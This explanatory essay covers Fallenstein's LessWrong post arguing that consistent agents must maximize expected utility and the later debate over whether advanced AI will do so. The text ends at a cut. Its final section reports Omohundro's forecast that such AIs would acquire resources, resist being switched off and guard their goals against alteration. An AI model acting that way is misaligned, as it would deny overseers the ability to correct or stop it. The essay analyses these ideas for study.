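# Fallenstein's "Why you must maximize expected utility" and the dispute over whether advanced AI will do so

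## The theorem the post explains and the doubt it set out to answer

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what its actions will lead to. The agent gives each possible result a number, called its utility. For each available action, it multiplies each result's utility by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind in 1738. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses exactly as if following the rule. Philosophers and economists have argued about the conditions ever since, because whether one ought to maximize expected utility seems to depend on whether one ought to meet them. Writers on AI safety have joined the argument because, if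 competent choice requires the four conditions, a sufficiently capable AI should meet them too.

Benja Fallenstein published "Why you must maximize expected utility" on 13 December 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The essay argues that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction must be an expected-utility maximizer. Fallenstein wrote it to prepare readers for a planned sequence of posts on another subject, updateless anthropics, but it doesn't rely on that subject, and Fallenstein hoped it would be useful by itself.

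Fallenstein takes probability for granted, writing for readers who already accept Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change with the evidence in a prescribed way. Fallenstein chose the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem, which takes the probabilities as given and derives only utilities from an agent's preferences, whereas Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both.

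### Preferences over lotteries

Fallenstein uses "outcome" to mean everything about a complete history of the world that matters to the agent's final values, and nothing else. Textbook examples use simple prizes such as holidays or sums of money. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, so taking a job or crossing a road is a lottery in this sense. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1.

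Lotteries can also have other lotteries as prizes. The mixture pL + (1−p)N gives the agent lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. Only the final probabilities matter, so a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of it.

Write L ≽ M when the agent holds L to be at least as good as M, L ≻ M when it holds L to be strictly better, and L ∼ M when it is indifferent. The four axioms are then these:

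- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be at least as good as the other. L ≽ M or M ≽ L. (Fallenstein calls such a preference relation total.)
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. For every N and every p above 0 and below 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.
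- Continuity: no outcome is so bad or so good that an arbitrarily small chance of it overrides every other preference. If L ≻ M ≻ N, there is some ε above 0 such that (1−ε)L + εN ≻ M and M ≻ (1−ε)N + εL.

In everyday cases, independence simply means that a person who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and nothing to a coin flip between coffee and nothing. Continuity sounds more alarming, since it implies that an agent will accept some small risk of death for a trivial gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes this seem somewhat less alarming with the example of people who deny that they would ever take such a risk but will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

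The theorem fails without the "if and only if" in Independence, which is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states only that a preference between two lotteries carries over to their mixtures with a third, and omits the converse. An agent can satisfy this one-way condition and the other three axioms even though no utility function fits its preferences. For example, an agent with two possible outcomes, A and B, might rank A for certain as the worst lottery and be indifferent among all the others, however small their chance of B. Expected utility would have to rise with the chance of B, which contradicts that indifference.

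With the axioms in their full form, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u, an assignment of a number to each outcome x, such that for all lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x).

Here L(x) is the probability of outcome x in lottery L, and each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. They also proved that u is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, so any other function v that represents the same preferences equals a·u + b, for some number b and some positive number a. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote proofs of the existence and uniqueness of u in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

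The proof that an agent ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms is short. Any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, which gives Completeness and Transitivity. Mixing L and M with the same N adds the same amount, (1−p) times the expected utility of N, to both sides of the comparison, which gives Independence. A small enough change in the probabilities changes expected utility as little as one likes, which gives Continuity. The converse is the surprising direction, because it starts from axioms that don't mention utilities and derives a utility for every outcome.

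### Putting numbers on preferences

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities could mean anything. They argued that your choices may show that you like tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk, but not by how much. Frank Ramsey found an answer in 1926, which von Neumann later rediscovered, by looking at how people choose among risks. Wolfgang Schwarz recounts both the challenge and the answer in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

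In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. We can assign a utility of 0 to Amsterdam, the worst prize, and 1 to Cardiff, the best. To find the utility of Bangkok, we compare a guaranteed trip there with a lottery that sends you to Cardiff with probability p and to Amsterdam otherwise. You prefer the lottery when p is close to 1 and Bangkok when p is close to 0, and you are indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 3/4, then the utility of Bangkok equals the lottery's expected utility, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

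The general proof works in much the same way. Take a lottery with an even chance of Bangkok and Amsterdam. By Independence, you can replace Bangkok with the gamble you find equally good, which leaves a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to a single chance of Cardiff, the best prize, and you prefer the lottery with the larger chance. So you would choose a 40% chance of Cardiff over the even chance of Bangkok (with Amsterdam as the alternative both times), since 0.4 is more than 0.375.

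The starting values of 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, and Bangkok comes out at 4, still three quarters of the way up, with every preference unchanged. The comparison in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is with temperature: 20 degrees Celsius looks like twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. For the same reason nobody can read off a VNM scale that one outcome is twice as good as another, or that an outcome with negative utility is bad. A single difference has no fixed size either. The gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is 0.75 on the first scale and 3 on the second. The ratio of two differences, however, is the same on both:

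(Bangkok − Amsterdam) / (Cardiff − Bangkok) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 / 1 = 3.

When v = a·u + b, the subtraction removes b and the division removes a. The ratio also tells you what odds you would need to accept a gamble. If you had a ticket to Bangkok, you would risk ending up with Amsterdam for a chance at Cardiff only if the odds of getting Cardiff were better than three to one.

Fallenstein warns against reading much more than this into the numbers. They represent which trade-offs between probabilities an agent will accept, and they need not match how good each outcome is. For other common mistakes, Fallenstein refers readers to *VNM expected utility theory*, a post by the LessWrong writer Academian. One is adding or comparing different people's utilities, even though each person's scale has its own zero and unit. The theory also allows caution about money. Someone who refuses to stake $100 on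 a 10% chance of $1,000 has a utility function in which u($100) is greater than 0.1·u($1,000) + 0.9·u($0).

### The Allais choices and the two pennies

An agent that breaks one of the axioms has no VNM utility function, and it may not see why it should want one. The usual answer is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. The simplest case involves Transitivity. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and begins with C. She pays a penny to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. Now she has what she started with and is three pence poorer. Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the money is incidental. The problem is that she has followed a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect she cares about and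 better in none.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, built a pump for agents that break Independence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, started from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais had made famous in 1953, and altered the figures to make the arithmetic easier:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |
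| Choice 2 | 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing |

According to Yudkowsky, most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, and a majority express both preferences when the same person faces both choices. The experimental evidence may be less consistent. One commenter on the essay went through a survey of the experiments and found that in 43% of them the most popular answer was the riskier option both times. Still, the common pattern is easy to sympathize with. If you take 1B, you may get nothing when you could have had $24,000 for certain. In the second choice you will probably get nothing either way, so losing one percentage point of probability seems minor next to a chance at another $3,000.

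But the second choice is only the first one at reduced odds. A 34% chance of getting 1A is a 34% chance of $24,000, which is 2A. A 34% chance of getting 1B is a 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33 chance of $27,000, which is 2B. In symbols, with N for the certainty of nothing,

2A = 0.34·(1A) + 0.66·N and 2B = 0.34·(1B) + 0.66·N.

Lotteries 2A and 2B are 1A and 1B, each mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. By Independence, an agent that prefers 1A to 1B must also prefer 2A to 2B.

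No choice of utilities gets around this. Set u($0) at 0, as the free choice of zero point allows. An agent that maximizes expected utility and prefers 1A must have

u($24,000) > 33/34 · u($27,000),

and multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34·u($24,000) > 0.33·u($27,000).

If it prefers 2B, it must have

0.34·u($24,000) < 0.33·u($27,000).

The last two lines contradict each other whatever the two utilities are, so it does not help to point out that the first $24,000 changes a person's life more than the next $3,000 would. Several readers of *The Allais Paradox* tried this defence, using the example of someone who will die without an expensive operation. That person should certainly take 1A but, as other readers replied, should also take 2A, since a 34% chance of living is better than a 33% chance.

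The common pattern of choices gives certainty a bonus, which expected utility theory does not allow. In a comment on the follow-up post *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained that, for the purpose of weighing outcomes, the difference between probabilities of 0.99 and 1 is exactly the same as the difference between 0.33 and 0.34. An agent can still care about its feelings. If missing a nearly certain prize would leave you far more frustrated than missing a long shot, then "nothing" is a different outcome in the two choices, and Independence no longer requires the choices to match.

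Allais thought the axiom was at fault, not the people. Yudkowsky replied with a game that uses a switch, initially set to A. At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, the player receives $24,000 if the switch is on A at 12:05, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is on B.

Before noon, a player who leaves the switch on A has a 34% chance of $24,000, and one who moves it to B has a 33% chance of $27,000. This is Choice 2, so a player with the common preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then comes up 12, the player faces Choice 1, between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. The switch is now where it started, and the player has lost two cents. If the die shows more than 34, the switch's position makes no difference, and the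 player has lost one cent. Whatever the die shows, the player would have done better to leave the switch alone.

Fallenstein found this argument impressive but not conclusive. Fallenstein granted that it is bad to behave in a way that always gives worse results than some alternative, but the game shows only that nobody should pay to move a switch and then pay to move it back. Someone might take the $24,000 when Choice 1 comes up alone, take the 33% chance when Choice 2 comes up alone, and refuse to make the first payment whenever a second offer is likely to follow. Her choices break Independence, and no utility function over sums of money describes them, yet nobody ever gets any money out of her. Fallenstein admitted that violating the axiom only when no one can exploit the violation would hardly be elegant, but could not at first see why it would be irrational.

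A related doubt was whether the argument applies to decisions with more at stake than pennies. An experimenter can run a volunteer through ten laboratory sessions with small prizes and reasonably expect the ten choices to be consistent. People deciding how to save the world will not face a series of similar decisions at slightly different odds, and there may be no one to sell them the switch.

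## Fallenstein's argument, step by step

Someone who breaks Independence only when nobody can exploit her will never lose money by it. Fallenstein responds by asking what she is trying to achieve. Suppose she wants to save as many lives as possible and must choose between plans with different chances of saving different numbers of people. It is hard to see how the better plan at 12:01 could depend on whether she had a chance to choose at 11:59. *Why you must maximize expected utility* therefore treats the axioms as conditions for having a consistent direction in which to steer the future, and the argument no longer depends on anyone exploiting her.

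### A formula for the genie

Fallenstein responds to the objection that people deciding how to save the world will face that choice only once, so it may seem pointless to ask what they would do in other situations. He replies that a perfect Bayesian could work out in advance what to do in every conceivable situation and record it all in a giant lookup table. It would then make a single choice, between tables. Human beings can't do that, so they need general principles, which also cover situations that never arise. Fallenstein compares the perfect Bayesian to a Carnot engine, the theoretically perfect heat engine. Nobody can build one, but people who build real engines can still learn from it.

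To set aside human limits, Fallenstein asks the reader to imagine a genie, an AI that is a perfect Bayesian, which no real AI could be. The reader must write the formula the genie uses to pick the best table. The formula has to rank every option the genie might have, with ties allowed, and select the highest-ranked option available. So if it selects A from A and B, it can't select B when C is also available.

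### What counts as an outcome

Alice, a manager, seems to break this rule. She has just decided to give Bob the same large bonus as last year. Then the head of another division asks her to recommend someone for a new project. Bob would love the project and be ideal for it, but she can't spare him, so she doesn't recommend him. She feels bad about this and gives him a larger bonus to make up for it. The option of recommending Bob, which she rejected, has changed her choice between the two bonuses.

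In the comments, Qiaochu Yuan suggested that the request might have taught Alice something about Bob's value, and Fallenstein agreed that new information can justify a new choice. Yuan then offered a cleaner case, in which Alice chooses between ice cream flavours and chance decides which ones are on offer. If she picks chocolate over vanilla, but picks vanilla when strawberry is also available, new information can't be the reason.

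Another defence is that Alice is really choosing between policies, one of which is "a larger bonus only if I could have recommended him". But if she may redescribe her options like this whenever she wants, any behaviour passes the test, and decision theory can't help her decide anything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later developed this worry much further.

Fallenstein allows Alice to care about "anything she damn well likes". But most features of the world make no difference to her, and the axioms have consequences for those features too. For example, nobody minds exactly how the atoms in the sun will be arranged tomorrow. Fallenstein is wary of ruling out preferences just because they look silly. You might well mind how an AI does its planning if it had planned out your whole life in detail, or if its planning involved conscious simulations of people, even if you first thought that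 nobody should care about this as an end in itself.

Fallenstein's one restriction is that preferences must concern the world and not which agent is acting. In one example, Alice and Carol each have an AI, and the two AIs have the same preferences and beliefs. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets and Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons, so only Carol's could blow up the Earth, though neither wants to. In a comment, Fallenstein filled in the rest of their preferences. An AI that could blow up the Earth within a month wants as many paperclips as possible, and an AI that couldn't wants staples. If an accident later destroys Alice's AI, the world fills up with paperclips, and if it destroys Carol's, with staples. The two AIs run the same formula but steer in different directions. Fallenstein would not call the formula itself a direction, because it gives one only after you specify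 who "I" refers to. The restriction allows you to want all AIs to refrain from planning out your life, but not to want this only of whichever AI is running your formula. It also allows Alice to want Bob to get more whenever the company could have given him the project and decided not to, though she has to work out whether that is what she really means.

This only partly answers the worry about redescription. The ban on "I" does limit what an outcome can include, but an offer at 11:59 is a fact about the world, so an agent that cares about the offer can include it. The person who wants to save lives doesn't care about the offer, so she can't include it. We can therefore apply the argument to an agent only once we know what it cares about, and someone who can observe only its behaviour may not know that.

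### From outcomes to probabilities

The genie doesn't know which outcome each action will lead to, so Fallenstein requires it to be indifferent between any two actions that give the same probability distribution over outcomes. Fallenstein warns that this is "not at all a mild assumption", though most accounts build it into their definitions. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a similar condition, called Reduction, as a fifth axiom.) Fallenstein argues that the outcomes already contain everything the agent cares about, so one action can be better than another only by making some outcomes more likely and others less, and that a Bayesian accepts that probabilities correctly represent how likely the outcomes are.

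Fallenstein gives much less argument for ranking all the distributions. The post only asserts that you should be able to order them from best to worst, "and all that", which brings in both Completeness and Transitivity. An ordering is part of what Fallenstein means by a consistent direction, and the genie does need some way to choose. But it could choose between two options without holding either to be at least as good as the other. Nothing in the post rules this out, so Completeness is closer to an assumption than a conclusion.

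### Omega's coin

Omega, a powerful being who appears in many of LessWrong's thought experiments, plans to toss a fair coin next Saturday and invites you to bet on it by post. A correct bet on heads wins you $10,000, and a correct bet on tails wins you $100. A wrong bet gets you $1 either way. Call the two lotteries H and T, and assume you prefer H.

Now suppose there is a 3% chance that urgent business has taken Omega away since it posted the invitation. In that case there will be no game, and Omega will probably send you a science fiction book worth $55 to $70 as a consolation. The lotteries become:

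| | 48.5% | 48.5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $10,000 | $1 | consolation |
| Bet on tails | $100 | $1 | consolation |

These are new distributions, and without Independence your preference for H over T doesn't settle how you should rank them. Fallenstein reasons that you would bet on heads if you knew Omega was still around, and wouldn't care if you knew it had gone. Your bet doesn't affect whether Omega goes, so you should bet on heads. If C is the consolation, the lotteries are 0.97·H + 0.03·C and 0.97·T + 0.03·C, so this is Independence with p = 0.97. Fallenstein requires the axiom to hold for all lotteries and probabilities because you can't rule out that the genie will face such a choice.

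Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, quotes a similar case from Savage. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy it now. Savage knew of almost no other decision principle that people accept so readily.

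The same reasoning counts against the common Allais choices, without a switch or pennies. A roll above 34 on the die corresponds to Omega's absence. If you would choose the certain $24,000 once the game goes ahead, and you get nothing either way if it doesn't, you should also prefer the 34% chance of $24,000 beforehand.

However, Omega's bet is an unusually easy case. Heads gives you $10,000 with the same probability that tails gives you $100, and the prizes are otherwise identical, so anyone who likes money will bet on heads, including people who make the common Allais choices. In the Allais problem, neither option is better prize for prize. As Russell notes, Independence is stronger than the corresponding rule for outcomes because it applies to mixtures of lotteries in general. So you can agree with Fallenstein about Omega and still reject the axiom.

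Fallenstein also appeals to how Bayesians handle evidence. Suppose you run an experiment to find out whether someone is a witch. If one result would be evidence that she is, the other must be evidence that she isn't, because

P(witch) = P(E)·P(witch | E) + P(not E)·P(witch | not E),

where E is the first result. Your present estimate is an average of the two estimates you might end up with. If one result would raise it and the other would leave it unchanged, it should already be higher. Independence is the same rule for how attractive an action seems. If one result would make the action more attractive and the other would make it no less so, you should find it more attractive already.

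For probabilities, this rule follows from the formula. But someone who sides with Allais disputes that the value of an action is also an average over what you might learn. The analogy makes Independence natural for a Bayesian but doesn't prove it.

### The parent's coin

A common objection to Independence involves a parent with one old car to give away and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to the younger child (Y) and giving it to the older (O), but would rather toss a coin than do either. Independence seems to forbid this. If Y ∼ O, mixing each of them equally with O gives

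½Y + ½O ∼ ½O + ½O = O,

so the coin toss is no better than simply giving the car to the older child.

Fallenstein asks whether this parent would be just as happy to let the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher decide which of them was better behaved, if the parent thought either answer equally likely. If not, the parent's objection is to Fallenstein's earlier assumption that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, since the teacher and the coin give the same probabilities. Both assumptions still hold if "I tossed a coin and my younger child got the car" is a different outcome from "I decided that my younger child would get the car", and the parent can prefer the first. But she can't value the 50% chance itself, because Fallenstein doesn't count it as a property of the world. Her own uncertainty is a property of the world, but the teacher would leave her equally uncertain, so that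 is probably not what she wants either.

A commenter compared the parent to a man collecting shells on a beach who has room for one more and finds two he likes equally. He has no reason to toss a coin and can just pick up the one on the left, but the parent has a reason to toss one because she wants her children to see that she has no favourite.

Another reader proposed giving the coin toss a higher utility than either of its results. A commenter replied that this works only if getting A by a coin toss is a different outcome from just getting A, and that with enough such distinctions, some utility function will make it rational to shoot yourself in the foot. The parent's distinction is easier to defend because she can explain why the toss matters to her, but the axioms provide no test for which distinctions are defensible.

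### Infinite torture and finite lives

Fallenstein thinks ordinary preferences satisfy Continuity, since people drive an extra mile to save $10 and don't call a doctor every time they sneeze, but doesn't think a coherent agent must satisfy it.

One commenter objected that hardly any driver knows the risk of an extra mile, so the drive doesn't reveal a considered trade-off. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, adds that even if people take such risks, it may be rational to refuse them. He also gives a better reason to expect Continuity in ordinary cases. He considers outcomes ranked in very small steps, such as lifetime incomes a dollar apart, and supposes that you would exchange any outcome for some gamble between its two neighbours. He also supposes that a better chance of winning can always make up for a slightly worse losing prize, and that a slightly better winning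 prize can make up for a worse chance. One step at a time, these trades lead to gambles between the best outcome and the worst. Someone who refuses to risk a catastrophe for a small gain must therefore refuse one of the small steps, presumably the one that crosses into catastrophe.

Fallenstein gives the example of someone who wants to save lives but refuses to accept any probability, however small, of infinitely many people being tortured forever. Fallenstein sees nothing incoherent in this. Russell similarly suggests that Continuity may be only a technical convenience.

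Even this person has a utility function in a certain sense. Fallenstein calls L much better than M, written L ≫ M, if L remains better after any sufficiently small change to the probabilities in both lotteries. In a mathematical appendix, Fallenstein assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and that the agent's preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and proves that there is a utility function u such that

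L ≫ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) > Σ M(x)·u(x).

As before, u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, u gives different numbers to at least two outcomes. Since "much better" implies "better", the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility whenever the two differ.

Suppose an agent minimizes the chance of infinite torture, and considers lives saved only when that chance is equal. It faces three outcomes: infinite torture, no torture with nobody saved, and no torture with a thousand people saved. As with the holiday in Bangkok, we give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, and find the middle outcome's utility by comparing it with gambles between the other two. Any gamble with less than a 100% chance of the best outcome carries some risk of torture, so the agent prefers the middle outcome. The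 threshold is therefore 1, which gives "nobody saved" the same utility as "a thousand saved", even though the agent prefers to save the thousand. The usual proof needs Continuity to show that the agent is indifferent at the threshold. Without Continuity, there is still always a threshold, but the agent may not be indifferent at it.

The expected utility of a plan is then 1 minus its chance of torture, regardless of how many lives it saves. A plan with a 1% chance of torture is much better than one with a 2% chance. Saving a thousand people for certain is better than saving nobody, but not much better, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture would reverse the preference.

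Fallenstein didn't expect the theorem to be new. Russell traces the subject to work by Melvin Hausner and James Wendel in 1952, which led to representing preferences with a ranked list of utilities. The agent compares two options by the first utility on the list and uses the second only to break ties. Fallenstein's u is the first, and lives saved would be the second.

Fallenstein then argues that you might as well give the genie only u, because exact ties should be rare. With three outcomes, the possible lotteries form a triangle, and those with the same expected utility lie on a line across it. With n outcomes, the lotteries form a space of n−1 dimensions, and those with a given expected utility occupy at most n−2 dimensions. Two options tie only if they fall on the same line or plane, which Fallenstein calls an infinitely small target.

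But options can lie on the same line by construction rather than by chance, as when two plans differ only in how many lives they save. Fallenstein's case is stronger for an ideal agent with a Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Such an agent will probably find some slight connection between its choice and the risk of torture, and there is little reason to expect all the connections to cancel. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, likewise thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the chances of infinite value cancelled exactly in every case. He uses this to show how extreme these preferences are, since an agent that ranks any chance of infinite value above any finite good would do nothing but pursue tiny chances of infinite value. Fallenstein accepts that finite lives would hardly matter to such an agent, and doubts that people would endorse these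 preferences on reflection. A commenter agreed, and found the certain destruction of all intelligent life obviously worse than a small enough chance of infinite torture.

Ties are more common for agents with limited computing power, who give heads and tails the same probability because a finer estimate would take too much computation. If two plans seem to carry the same risk of torture, Fallenstein advises spending any remaining computing power on a better estimate of the risk, not on counting lives. That is sound for an agent with these preferences while it still has time. But if its estimates are still equal when it has to act, it can save the thousand people without, as far as it can tell, adding to the risk. An AI that leaves out the second concern and has only u would be indifferent between the plans, so it might not save them.

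The proof also requires finitely many outcomes. Russell allows infinitely many and extends Independence to infinite mixtures of lotteries. He proves that the list of utilities may then be infinitely long but still has a first entry, so the agent still has a most important concern.

### Objections in the comments

One reader of *Why you must maximize expected utility* thought the title should have been "Why you already maximize expected utility", since any way of choosing must maximize something. Yuan replied that most people don't maximize the expectation of any utility function. Their preferences between the same two distributions can change when someone describes the results as losses instead of gains. Fallenstein's claim is about how people should choose, so this doesn't refute it, but most people would have to change how they choose to comply with it.

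Another commenter admitted having circular preferences. Others said they would treat a circle in their own preferences as a bug and try to fix it. Someone asked why nobody is getting rich by running money pumps if such circles are common. The answer was that people refuse to trade once they notice they are going in a circle, though shops can still profit from a single step.

Richard Kennaway gave the example of a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is half a degree below the set temperature and off when it is half a degree above. It controls the temperature quite reliably, yet it doesn't compare lotteries or assign probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Fallenstein could reply that the argument concerns agents that already have Bayesian beliefs and care about outcomes, but the thermostat still shows that a system can steer toward something without having the kind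 of preferences the axioms describe. Kennaway also asked how much an outcome has to include. If an outcome is the entire future the agent can affect, nobody can calculate with it. Fallenstein's definition leaves out whatever the agent doesn't care about, but what remains may still be far too much to compute.

Another objection was based on a comparison with average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize a population's average welfare. Most people would rather give one unit of utility to each of a billion people than a billion and one units to a single person. Why, then, should you prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion and one units to one unit for certain? The reply was that you prefer the gamble by definition, because assigning those utilities to the outcomes just means that you prefer it. This is correct for VNM utilities, but it doesn't justify the axioms used to derive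 them.

The most general criticism compared the post to using Arrow's theorem to argue for dictatorship. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of attractive conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails. Most people would give up one of the other conditions rather than conclude that we need a dictator. Defenders of the post answered that Arrow's result concerns rankings, and that voting methods based on numerical utilities can escape it. They were right about Arrow, but the critic's point was that a theorem doesn't settle whether to accept its conclusion or drop a premise. That depends on how good the case for each axiom is.

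Wei Dai raised a related problem about groups. In standard procedures for joint decisions, the group's ranking of two options can depend on which others are available. This raises the question of whether such a group lacks a coherent direction, and whether a person with several conflicting values does too. Fallenstein was inclined to say that such a group does, and gave an example in which one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A coin toss decides which agent controls the universe. If the paperclip agent wins, the universe can hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples, and if the staple agent wins, the numbers are reversed. Each does far better if they agree beforehand that the winner will make what the loser wants. Fallenstein suspected that a group whose members have fixed bargaining power would maximize a weighted sum of their expected utilities, which is a coherent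 direction, but had no worked-out proposal.

Fallenstein rejected the comparison between a single person and a group, and said that people have a responsibility to choose how to trade off their own goals without waiting for a formula to do it. Dai didn't see where this responsibility came from. He was trying to find out what his preferences were, or should be, and thought that bargaining between parts of himself might be one way to do it.

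## Whether advanced AI will maximize expected utility, and what that would predict

Fallenstein's genie is a metaphor that helps people work out what a consistent direction would require of them, and the argument would be just as good if nobody ever built an AI. A forecast about machines also needs a reason to expect that real systems, which engineers build for many purposes, will end up satisfying the axioms. One such reason was already circulating five years before Fallenstein's post.

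### From wasted resources to utility functions

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, considered systems that understand their own workings and can rewrite them. He saw that the axioms alone would not support a prediction, since a system that developed in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey them. He thought it more convincing to show what a system would lose by breaking them. Everything a system does takes space, time, matter and energy, and Omohundro called anything that uses these resources without benefiting the system a vulnerability. For example, an agent with circular preferences among three cities will waste time and fuel driving between them even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

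Omohundro expected self-improvement to remove such vulnerabilities whether the system started out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem-prover. The result would be an agent that has a utility function and a set of probabilities and chooses by expected utility. Evolution doesn't produce such agents. Omohundro described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Evolution would correct this only if such bumpers were common enough to affect how many offspring the birds had. A self-improving system can look for its weaknesses in advance, including in situations it has never met. He therefore thought the rational agent of economics textbooks, a poor model of humans, would fit AIs much better.

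He also predicted that, because more resources help with almost any goal, these agents would tend to use what they have efficiently, acquire more, protect themselves from being switched off, and look for new ways to increase their utility. They would also guard their utility functions against alteration. For example, a machine built to play chess would have reason to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space. An explicit goal to the contrary can override these tendencies, but the agent will then do less well on its other goals.

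Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, written in 2017 for the explanatory website Arbital, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on self-modification. In its example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. He can spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three lives, or $1 million on a liver transplant that will save one. If he buys the transplant but not the machine, he could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000 by doing the reverse. Apart from complications with options too large for his remaining budget, he can avoid all such mistakes only by spending as if he had put a consistent price on a life, even if he has no such price in mind.

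The same goes for someone who cares about several things. A trader with eight apples and one orange swaps the apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with. No single exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange and then accepted fewer when she traded two oranges back. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to gambles, where the agent has to weight each result by something that behaves like a probability.

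Yudkowsky doesn't expect advanced AI to be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computation in any complicated problem. He expects it to look coherent to humans. According to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, whatever process made an AI so capable will probably have removed every self-defeating habit we could see, so the AI will look to us as if it had a consistent utility function and consistent beliefs. Any circular behavior that remains will be too subtle for us to notice. This claim is more modest than Omohundro's, since it allows that the AI may not contain anything resembling a utility function.

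### The missing money pump

Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments: an agent that does not maximize expected utility will follow dominated strategies, so a sufficiently capable agent will maximize it. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, set out a simple version, while noting that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced. It has three premises:

- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
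- Avoidance: AI with roughly human abilities or better will not be exploitable in this way, because people will work hard to make it competent, and exploitability interferes with competence.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Exploitability and Avoidance together imply that such an AI will satisfy all four axioms and therefore, by the VNM theorem, maximize expected utility. Informativeness isn't needed for that conclusion, but without it the conclusion would be of little use.

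Bales objects that Exploitability lacks support, because nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate Continuity. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Suppose it also prefers A⁻, which is A with the agent a penny poorer, to B. It must then prefer A⁻ to every gamble between A and C, so it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, or even a one-in-a-trillion chance. This is not a guaranteed loss, because the agent reduces its risk in return for the penny, though the payment may look foolish. Bales doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid such payments.

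The objection only partly undermines the forecast. As in the case of infinite torture, an agent that satisfies the other three axioms can still have a utility function for its most important concern and use everything else only to break ties. Such an AI would not be an expected-utility maximizer in the full VNM sense, but it might pursue its main concern even more single-mindedly than one. The completeness axiom may be harder to defend. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for it works when the aim is to predict behaviour, whereas Elliott Thornley denies that there are any coherence theorems.

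### A utility function for a twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah had argued against what Bales calls Informativeness. Shah argued that a system can maximize expected utility without being goal-directed. A goal-directed system is, roughly, one that consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely.

Imagine a robot that only twitches. Each second it twitches left, twitches right or stays still, and a table of random numbers fixes which of these it does in every possible situation. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action. Shah's utility function is

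U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's table gives action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

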